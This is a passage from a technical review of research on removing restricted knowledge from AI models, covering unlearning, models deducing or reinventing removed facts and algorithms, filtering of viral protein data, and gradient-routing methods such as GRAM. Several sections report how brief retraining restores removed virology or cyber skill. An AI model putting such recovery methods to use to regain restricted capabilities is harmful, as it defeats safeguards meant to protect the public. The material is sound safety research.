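Now give Wyatt a sister, Nora. The model knows that Nora is Camila's child and that Nora is Wyatt's sister, so it again follows that Wyatt is Camila's child. Call the target fact $f$, the two facts about Xavier $a$ and $b$, and the two facts about Nora $c$ and $d$. Deleting only $f$ achieves nothing, because either pair restores it. Deleting $f$ and $a$ still leaves $c$ and $d$. The smallest sets that work are

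$$\{f,a,c\},\quad \{f,a,d\},\quad \{f,b,c\},\quad \{f,b,d\}.$$

Each takes three deletions, and two of them are collateral, meaning they remove facts nobody objected to, such as who Camila's husband is. With $n$ separate derivations, the developer needs $n+1$ deletions, $n$ of them collateral. Fewer are needed when derivations share a fact. If $a$ were part of both, deleting $f$ and $a$ would be enough. But if $a$ itself follows from other kept facts, the developer has to break those derivations too, which takes more deletions.

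Wu and colleagues built a larger family of 100 fictitious people, with 400 facts about relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. Removing a single fact so that it can't be deduced from the rest can take more than ten deletions. They taught the facts to four language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. They scored each result on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the method removed, measured on whichever such set it came closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

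No combination of method and model averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the target text, applied to Llama2-7b. Raising its recall to 0.8 reduced accuracy to 0.77. With 700 facts in the collection, removing one meant losing roughly 160 others. Losses were greatest among the facts most closely related to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent at this level of recall kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. Removing only the target fact was easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss elsewhere.

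The test was demanding in one respect, because the methods received only the target fact and had to find the supporting facts themselves. A developer who knew all the rules could have given them the whole set, but nobody has a complete list of rules for dangerous biology. The supporting facts may also come from other subjects. For example, someone who knows how a programming language copies text and how a program lays out its memory can work out that an overlong input can overwrite neighbouring memory. Programming courses routinely teach both facts, and a restriction on cybersecurity would not cover either.

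The closure describes what somebody could deduce, which may be more than the model will deduce by itself. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested the models' own deductions by asking questions that reach a forgotten fact indirectly. One asks on which continent a person held citizenship, without naming the country. For each type of question, they measured the proportional fall in accuracy after unlearning,

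$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

Researchers unlearned facts from Llama 3.1 8B with the task vector method, which subtracts the parameter change that extra training on the target text would produce. Accuracy fell by 59 percent on direct questions and 64 percent on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 28 percent when the model had to reason backwards from a consequence that turned out to be false. A developer who tested only with direct questions would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

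The pattern was sometimes reversed. RMU reduced the same model's accuracy by 22 percent on direct questions and by 81 percent on questions that require eliminating alternatives. A model that can still answer the direct question has evidently kept the fact, so the larger drop probably reflects damage to its reasoning.

### Reinventing forgotten algorithms

Inferring a family relationship takes only a step or two of logic. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a much harder case in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, then gave the models programming problems that called for those algorithms.

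The researchers used three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and unlearned each algorithm separately. During unlearning, the model answered questions about the algorithm, a second model judged the answers, and training rewarded those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. The researchers excluded programming problems from this stage so that the models wouldn't just learn to refuse them. Afterwards, on average across the algorithms, 90 to 96 percent of each model's answers to test questions revealed nothing about the target algorithm.

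In the second stage, each problem had a time limit that ruled out much slower methods. The model could run code, and when an attempt failed, a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general idea of the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

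| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. They recovered 11 of the 12 that a programming site rates as easier and none of the six it rates as harder. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the problems that called for Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short codes, in 94 percent of attempts, even though 98 percent of its answers about Huffman coding had revealed nothing about the method.

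No model recovered the other nine unaided. These include Strassen's method, the Hungarian method for matching workers to jobs, and KMP, a fast way of searching text. With a general hint, models succeeded at least once on five of the nine, and with a step-by-step hint, on all nine. The models could therefore still carry out a method explained to them, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology supplied in the prompt.

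A few of the failures are unrelated to unlearning. Both Qwen models scored zero on Strassen's method before unlearning, so only Gemma's fall from 61 percent to zero is informative for that method.

The successes are also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues concede that unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm, so a model that produces it might be partly remembering it. They therefore treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent. Whether a model remembers or invents the algorithm hardly matters to a developer, since the restriction fails either way, but it affects how well the results support the claim that models can infer removed knowledge.

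The nine failures also don't prove that the knowledge was gone. In a separate experiment without any unlearning, the researchers prevented four models from writing the names of algorithms, which lowered success rates by an average of 23 percentage points. On the Stoer-Wagner algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 70 percent to zero and Gemma-4-12B from 93 percent to zero. The parameters hadn't changed, so these models presumably lacked a cue for recalling the algorithm. Banning the names also lowered scores on general tests of programming and mathematics by a few points, far too little to explain a fall to zero. A model that has undergone unlearning may fail for the same reason, and a restriction that only removes the cue is unreliable.

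Better reasoning seems to help recovery. The two Qwen models are the same size, but the Thinking version writes out long reasoning before it answers. Without hints, it kept 37 percent of its original success rate, compared with 17 percent for the Instruct version. More persistence didn't help it recover more algorithms. Comments from a stronger model raised its success rate from 20.5 to 36.6 percent, but the number of algorithms it recovered stayed at ten. All the unlearned models were far less capable than current frontier models, and nobody knows how many of the nine a frontier model could reinvent.

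### Skills that depend on simpler skills

A model can also acquire a restricted skill during training if the permitted material teaches most of what the skill requires. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when a network can learn a narrow skill without first learning simpler ones.

They used an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit has its own fixed set of four task bits, which the network has to discover. When one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its four task bits. When all four are on, the correct answer is the parity of all 16. If $I_j$ is the set belonging to control bit $j$, then

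$$p_j = \bigoplus_{i \in I_j} x_i, \qquad y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding and keeping only whether the result is odd. If the four component parities are 1, 0, 1 and 1, three of them are odd and the answer is 1.

Learning the 16-bit parity directly is extremely hard because finding only some of the bits doesn't improve accuracy. Even a network that has found 15 of them does no better than guessing, since the last bit changes the answer half the time. There are about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Training doesn't try these sets one by one, but the counts roughly indicate how much easier the four-bit component tasks are.

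Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four component tasks and the composite task, and another 40 on the composite task alone. Of those trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples.

This probably happens because a network computes the four component parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in its second, so it only has to learn parities of four values. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task less often, in 19 cases out of 40, and much more slowly, which supports this explanation. They still did better than the networks trained without the component tasks, so the second layer can't explain the whole benefit of those tasks.

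Removing the simpler skills could prevent a network from learning the complex one, but the skills underlying a dangerous one are often ones the developer wants to keep, such as programming or reading a technical paper. If a model has those skills, the examples of the restricted skill that escape a filter could teach it far more than they otherwise would. The experiment doesn't show that a skill can arise without any examples of it, because both groups of networks trained on the composite task. The researchers also didn't vary the number of composite examples to see how few would suffice.

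Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that narrow training works well in some fields. Developers don't have to train a self-driving car on a large body of text, for example. No one knows how strongly real skills depend on one another in this way.

### Cutting one skill out of a general network

If a narrow skill sometimes requires broad training, a developer could train a general network and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this by permanently deleting neurons (pruning). They trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three component tasks and one composite, and tried to keep the networks' ability to do the first composite task while removing their ability to do the second. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the first composite task changed, and then deleted neurons starting with those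 that changed it least.

The networks were densely connected, with no obvious division between the two families. Accuracy on the first task fell quickly under pruning, but a short period of retraining on that task often restored it. The retraining was too short to teach the task from nothing, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could while keeping the first task recoverable, some of the second was often recoverable too. How hard the tasks were to separate depended heavily on the random starting point.

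The two families used entirely different task bits. Their overlap therefore came from how the network had arranged its computation and had nothing to do with the subject matter, which makes it avoidable in principle. Michaud and colleagues could reduce it by training further on the first task with a penalty on the size of each neuron's parameters,

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

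where each group $g$ contains the parameters going into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the first task needs them. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first task, and they could not bring back the second at any level of pruning.

This pruning method suits a developer who wants a specialised tool, because it keeps one task and discards everything else. A capability restriction has to remove only one subject. When the researchers wanted a small network that recognised only even handwritten digits, pruning a larger one took fewer examples than training from scratch or training on the larger network's outputs. A pruned version of Llama-3.2-1B also learned to predict Python files much more efficiently than small models built in either of those ways.

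One result on Llama counts against dividing a network by subject. After a moderate amount of retraining, deleting the parts estimated to matter least for Python worked no better than deleting parts at random. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, destroyed their models' programming ability by switching off code neurons, but they didn't retrain the models, so the two findings are compatible. A neuron's importance may reflect what the network uses now, not what it could rebuild from the remaining parts. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, so these models may also have kept a lot that pruning was meant to remove.

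### Learning a subject from outside it

Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from restricted material that was present in its training data, as scraps of French in English documents. The scraps were too small to change what a document was about, but a filter on individual tokens might have caught them.

In other cases, the skill arises without any restricted material, because it draws on regularities that hold both inside and outside the subject. Researchers can measure this with protein language models, which train on the amino acid sequences of proteins and learn to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a text model predicts words. It is also much clearer whether a protein comes from a virus than whether a paragraph is about medicine. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues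 (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Their strictest filter removed viral proteins and the non-viral proteins that closely resemble them, 4.8 percent of the data in total.

Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral sequences and hardly changed their performance on non-viral ones. But the filtered models still had considerable ability with viruses. In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. Their score was the correlation between this ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest to the largest model size, the unfiltered model's average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The score of a model trained without any viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much (uncertainty range 13 to 60 percent).

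This model learned at least something from non-viral proteins that applies to viral ones. Its training data went through the second-strictest filter, which left in close non-viral relatives of viral proteins, so some of the improvement may come from near-copies and the rest from general rules about how proteins work. At the two largest model sizes, filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein would remain stable than of whether it would still function. That fits the explanation based on general rules, because the physics of folding is the same in every protein.

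When Maiwald and colleagues further trained the largest strictly filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its predictions for viral proteins also improved. The extra training closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests, and 33 percent on another set whose proteins were not closely related to any in the extra training. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so the filter still made a difference.

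However, the transfer had clear limits. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, a model with 650 million parameters remained about as good as before on the families it had seen but did not generalise well to the missing ones. At the largest size, almost all the clear damage to mutation predictions was in one family, the retroviruses. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. This may be because there was little skill to lose, since models of this type are relatively poor at predicting viral mutations in general, rather than because the skill came from elsewhere.

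### Where Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, is the most striking example, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 in response to the capabilities it had seen in this new model. The project gives selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software. According to *DeepLearning.AI*'s article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

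Outsiders have tested the model's skill but not the explanation for it. The UK's AI Security Institute found the model a step up from earlier frontier models. In controlled tests, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to do so and given access. Only Anthropic can know what the training contained, so the account of where the skill came from is a developer's claim about its own product. In its system card for the model, Anthropic reports a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 on many tests, not just security tests. A general improvement would produce this pattern, but so would general training mixed with some security material.

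Taken at face value, the claim suggests that a developer can't prevent a cyber skill from developing by leaving security tasks out of the later stages of training. It doesn't show how well filtering the initial data would have worked. A model trained without security tasks may still have learned a great deal about security from manuals, reports of past flaws and discussions among programmers in its initial training data. Without that text, the same training in coding and reasoning might have produced much less cyber skill.

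Such a filter would probably still do worse in cybersecurity than in virology. A model can't deduce the sequence of an unfamiliar virus from general principles, so removing the sequences removes information it can't get any other way. But much of the skill of finding a flaw in a program is understanding what the program does, and a developer who sells a coding assistant can't remove that understanding.

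### How far the evidence on scale reaches

In experiments so far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were better at filling gaps from permitted material. Token filtering slowed medical learning more in Rathi and Radford's larger models than in their smaller ones, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found the same for viral proteins in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and note that Roland and colleagues report it for language models of up to 5 billion. In the protein models, the effect was still growing when training stopped, which suggests that longer training would have made the filter look even more effective.

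This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which a big enough model makes up for any missing subject. It is less reassuring about the danger itself. Let $U(N)$ be the score of an unfiltered model with $N$ parameters on the restricted skill, and $F(N)$ the score of a filtered one. In these studies, filtering "became more effective" in the sense that the gap

$$U(N) - F(N)$$

grew. Whether the filtered model is dangerous depends on $F(N)$ alone. On viral mutations, both scores rose with size, and the gap widened only because the unfiltered model improved faster. If there is some level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous, a filtered model of this kind could still reach it, at a larger size than the unfiltered one. The token-filtering result for medicine is stronger on this point, since the estimated slowdown was so large that scale seems to have brought the filtered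 models little or no medical progress.

Stricter filtering also brought diminishing returns. For the 650-million-parameter protein model, removing 42 times as many entries increased the damage to viral predictions by only about 1.6 times. Maiwald and colleagues could also restore the lost performance with little compute by training on the removed sequences, although larger models needed more.

All the models in these studies are far smaller than current frontier systems, and most of the protein results come from a single training run for each model size and filter. Extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger is a guess, though a reasonable one for knowledge that appears only in the removed material.

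The trend is least informative about skills that a model can reach by reasoning. Protein models don't reason in words, and a language model with 1.8 billion parameters can do little of it. In the reinvention study, the Qwen model that reasoned at length kept about twice as large a share of its original success as its counterpart did. Models now improve through training in reasoning as well as through size, and none of these experiments measured whether a filter stays effective as reasoning training increases.

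## Training a network to keep a subject in separate parameters

Filtering fails if it misses much of the forbidden material, and unlearning starts only after the network has mixed its subjects together. A developer can instead train the network on everything but control which parameters each document changes. If virology papers change only one small block of parameters, deleting that block after training should remove most of the virology. A person still has to name the subject, as with a filter, but training then organizes part of the network around that subject.

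### Gradient routing

For each training example, an algorithm works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the example. In the simplest version, an example $z$ changes parameter $\theta_i$ by

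$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, a_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $a_i(z)$ is a mask that the developer chooses. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 means that the example leaves the parameter alone. The whole network still helps to predict the example, since the mask affects only what the network learns from it.

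To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add spare neurons to some layers of an untrained network. They train the network so that labelled material on the subject mostly changes the spare neurons, then delete those neurons. A short round of training on permitted text repairs some of the disruption the deletion causes.

The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story mentioning a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When all of those stories were labeled, data filtering held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

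A test on virology gave a weaker result. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology papers from the WMDP forget set and by about 1.9 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to virology. After brief training on web text and then on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the papers, but only 0.03 above on web text.

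A reader of *Gradient Routing*, the researchers' forum post summarising the work, objected that this comparison was unfair because the model had been retrained on many different web pages but repeatedly on the same two virology papers. The researchers agreed and retrained it on its ordinary training mixture instead. Loss on web text then returned almost to its original value, while loss on the virology papers stayed about 0.1 higher, meaning that the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10 percent less probability on average. The deletion evidently had a small effect specific to virology.

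### Selective Gradient Masking

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the outputs of neurons. The gradient reaches earlier layers through those outputs, so blocking it also disturbs what the earlier layers learn. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute the whole gradient and then set parts of it to zero, so the masks affect only the chosen parameters. Wybitul and colleagues later used this method, called Selective Gradient Masking, to build models with different degrees of entanglement.

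To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology. The reserved part had 64 of the layer's 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Each article fell into one of three groups.

| Article | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology parameters only |
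| Marked as not biology | All except the biology parameters | All except the biology parameters |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the articles marked as not biology makes the network able to work without the biology parameters. In this experiment, the researchers marked a random 10 percent of the articles outside biology this way and treated the other 90 percent as unlabelled. After training, they set the biology parameters to zero.

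They compared the result with two filters, one that left out only biology articles and a stricter one that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The models had 254 million parameters. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, so 95 percent means a compute ratio of roughly 0.05.

| Test articles | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out | Selective Gradient Masking |
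|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures are gains. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to the related subjects. It removed slightly more biology than the filter for biology alone, but did much more damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be good enough in a setting like this, since both filters already removed almost everything detectable from the loss. They expect the case for their method to be stronger in frontier models, which may learn a lot from the few documents that a filter misses.

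The removal was about as hard to undo as filtering. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The model that had unlearned biology with RMU returned to the ordinary model's loss after 13 million biology tokens. The model with masked training took 92 million, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data. The strictly filtered model also took 92 million, and the model with only biology filtered out took 85 million. Some of the removal was easier to undo, though. Among models that started with the same loss on general knowledge, the masked model at first recovered biology faster than the one with only biology filtered out.

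The undeleted model from the main experiment would not have served biologists well, because even with its biology parameters in place it did only as well on biology as a model trained with 85 percent less compute. A few dozen neurons per layer were evidently too few to learn the subject well when the rest of the network could not learn from articles labelled as biology. With a larger reserved part and looser masks, the loss of effective compute was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after.

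### GRAM: modules that an operator can switch off

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in 2026 to give a developer both versions, and many others, from one training run. Roland and colleagues add several small blocks of neurons to each layer, next to the usual large block. The large block is the core module, and each small one is an auxiliary module for a subject that the developer may want to restrict. If $E_1$ is the core module, $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the auxiliary modules and $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activity entering the layer, the output is

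$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. This resembles a mixture of experts, but no router chooses the modules. During training the label on the data decides which modules are on, and afterwards the operator decides.

For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both contribute to the predictions. The batch always updates the virology module, but it updates the core and the other shared parameters only some of the time. Batches of general text always update the core. The developer controls the process with three settings.

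- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on a restricted subject. In the main test, Roland and colleagues used it to show the model three or four times as much of each subject as its natural share.
- The auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the probability that a batch on a restricted subject also updates the core. At 0 the isolation is strictest, and at 1 the core learns from everything.
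- The core robustness, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the probability that a random auxiliary module is on, and learns, while the model reads general text. If it is 0, a module that is on can interfere with general text it never trained on. If it is 1, the core comes to rely on having some module on. In tests on children's stories, the compute ratio on general stories with every auxiliary module off then fell to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at middling values.

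To restrict a subject, the operator sets its $m_i$ to 0. Four auxiliary modules give 16 combinations, whereas a developer using filtering would have to train a separate model for each. The operator can also restrict a subject partially. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number that rose from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose steadily and performance on general text hardly changed.

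Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on a model with 26 million parameters, using four topics of children's stories as the restricted subjects. They compared it with filtering and two other methods. One trains a general model without the restricted topics, then adds a low-rank adapter (a compact set of extra parameters) for each topic. The other, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The figures are compute ratios.

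| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results here are nearly the same as filtering's, while retraining undid almost all of MaxEnt's unlearning. The ratios on removed topics are high for every method because children's stories are similar to one another.

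### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rare in ordinary training data. The general and specialist papers were processed the same way, so that the comparison would measure knowledge rather than familiarity with the layout of a paper.

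Roland and colleagues found that GRAM and filtering gave similar results on general text, on the subjects they kept and on the subjects they removed. GRAM used a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed to produce five versions. With the virology module on, the compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. Brief retraining on the forbidden subjects restored little of GRAM's ability in them but reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

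The adapters did about equally well, which leaves fewer reasons to prefer GRAM. They never expose the general model to the restricted subjects, and they also need only one main training run. GRAM did better when several modules were on at once. Adding adapters together made the model worse, and Roland and colleagues can't yet explain why. They also warn that small amounts of specialist data favour adapters, so the two methods might differ more in longer training.

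"Cybersecurity" in this experiment meant scientific papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. In one sentence that the researchers used to show which words the removal affects, the loss rose on words such as "attack" and "misclassify". That sentence defines the success rate of an attack on a machine-learning system as the share of attempts that make a classifier mislabel its input, and knowing this would do little for someone breaking into a server. Predicting the text of such papers is also very different from writing an exploit, so the test shows that GRAM can isolate a body of text but is much weaker evidence that it can isolate the skill that worries developers.

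None of the main measures is specific to an adjacent set such as immunology or secure programming, so the test can't show how much damage GRAM does there.

To test whether the method suits larger models, Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion, and kept only virology among the restricted subjects. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. Compute ratios on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while those on general text stayed near 1. The researchers suggest that a small model gains mostly from learning how language works, which it can do without the restricted papers, while a larger model has more to gain from the subject itself. As with filtering, the restricted model's absolute ability could still rise as the ratio falls.

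Resistance to retraining also improved with size, but the test got easier to pass because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the subject's original training data for the smallest model and about a five-hundredth for the largest. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, probably because they had changed how training combined its batches without readjusting the auxiliary factor.

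### Absorption

All of these comparisons with GRAM assume that the developer labelled every document correctly. Roland and colleagues also removed half the labels at random from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled documents as general text, so the model learned the restricted subjects from them. For unlabelled batches, GRAM kept every module on and updated all parameters. With the auxiliary modules turned off after training, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. General damage to the model can't explain much of the difference, since the ratio on general text was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

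This is surprising, because nothing prevented the core from learning virology from the unlabelled papers. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their experiments and named it absorption. They propose that labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features then also respond to unlabelled text on the same subject and improve the predictions. This reduces the error, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

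A model with two parameters shows how this could work. Let $c$ be what the core contributes to predicting virology and $m$ what the module contributes, and suppose that a perfect prediction needs $c + m = 1$. The loss on unlabelled text is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c - m)^2,$$

and its gradient is the same for both parameters, so training changes them equally. If labelled papers have already raised $m$ to 0.8 while $c$ is 0, only 0.2 is left to learn. Training on unlabelled papers ends with $c = 0.1$ and $m = 0.9$, and switching off the module leaves the core with a tenth of the skill. Without the module, $c$ would have risen to 1. A real network has many parameters and sees labelled and unlabelled text together, but the reason the core learns so little is the same.

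If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the module is off while the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found this with DEMix, an older design that uses only one subject module at a time. The forbidden module was never trained on the unlabelled forest stories, so another module learned about forests instead. Deleting the forbidden module then didn't remove the model's knowledge of forests unless every story had a label.

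Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well. They call the result leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens that the masked model read}}.$$

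Leakage is 1 by definition for filtering. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data, the masked model performed as well on Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In a separate test, the researchers measured which parameters a story would change when no masks applied. Relative to the size of the parameters in each part, Spanish stories mostly changed the Spanish parameters and English stories mostly changed the ordinary ones, which is the pattern expected from absorption. But the ordinary parameters still received updates from Spanish stories almost as large as those from English ones, so update size can't be the whole explanation.

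Spanish and English are also unusually easy to tell apart because they share few words, so a module can absorb Spanish without absorbing English. A virology module might absorb some immunology as well. Roland and colleagues only hypothesize that absorption occurs in GRAM, and they haven't tested this directly.

### Who decides where the subject ends

Absorption helps when a developer has failed to label some of the forbidden material, because the module can learn from that material without a label. But no person checks what the module absorbs. That depends on how strongly the module's features respond to each unlabelled text, and so on which texts the network represents as similar.

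In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, this effect spread from one word to related words. They trained a model with 303 million parameters so that, in the middle layers, predicting the word "California" adjusted the model through only one of the numbers passed from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Sacramento", "Los" (the start of "Los Angeles"), and the state names "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida" and "Arizona".

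A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of California would be glad to remove Sacramento too but would probably want to keep Texas. In the network, both are close to California, Sacramento because it is in the state and Texas because it is also a state. The label "California" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of closeness. The result only shows which words the number came to be associated with, not how much the model would forget about Texas if someone deleted the number.

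The two-parameter model suggests how switching off a module could also reduce skill in a neighbouring subject. Suppose the virology module responds half as strongly to vaccine papers as to virology papers, so the prediction for vaccine papers is $c + \tfrac{1}{2}m$. If $m$ is already 0.8, the module contributes 0.4 to that prediction. Training on vaccine papers then raises $c$ from 0 to 0.48 and $m$ to 1.04. Switching off the module leaves a prediction of 0.48, so the model loses about half its skill with vaccines, although nobody labelled a vaccine paper as forbidden.

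Something like this may have happened in a model trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues labelled only biology articles, but with their method the model lost 38 percent of its effective compute on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, compared with 7 percent with a filter that used the same labels. The gap between the two methods was 31 points on these subjects and 15 points on general knowledge, so perhaps half of the 31 points is a loss that the method causes on all subjects. The rest presumably came from deleting parameters that held knowledge of these subjects.

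Whether that loss is a problem depends on what knowledge the deletion removed. An article on tuberculosis, for example, explains both how the bacterium reproduces and how long patients take antibiotics. If the deletion removed knowledge of how the bacterium reproduces, it corrected a labeling error, because that material is biology even though the article was labeled as medicine. If it removed knowledge of the treatment, that was collateral damage. Asking the model questions about each topic would distinguish the two cases, but measuring its average loss on medical articles can't.

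The developer can limit absorption by labelling more text as permitted. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90 percent of the articles outside biology could update the biology parameters. In GRAM with full labels, similarity has much less effect on where knowledge is stored, because each module was on for only about 5 percent of general batches in the main test. GRAM's partial-labelling test turned every module on for every unlabelled batch, so the modules could absorb much more. A developer worried that the virology module would absorb vaccine papers could label them as general text, and the core would then have to learn them mostly without that module.

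This brings back a problem from filtering, since the papers that are most important to label are also the hardest to classify, such as a paper on an epidemic model that compares two vaccines. But with modules, the developer can check the result before committing to it, by switching off the virology module and testing the model on immunology. This takes minutes, and switching the module back on restores the knowledge. After filtering, the developer would have to train another model to find out what the removed documents had contributed.

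### Subjects that overlap too much to separate

Better labels would not help where a permitted skill and a forbidden one need the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when capabilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues think that removing a capability may necessarily harm those entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could plausibly reduce that harm.

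The auxiliary spread shows this trade-off even in children's stories. As Roland and colleagues raised the spread from 0 to 1, the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics they kept. The shared parameters had learned something from the restricted topics that helped with other stories. But the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Every value that let the model benefit from the restricted stories also left it more capable on the restricted topics.

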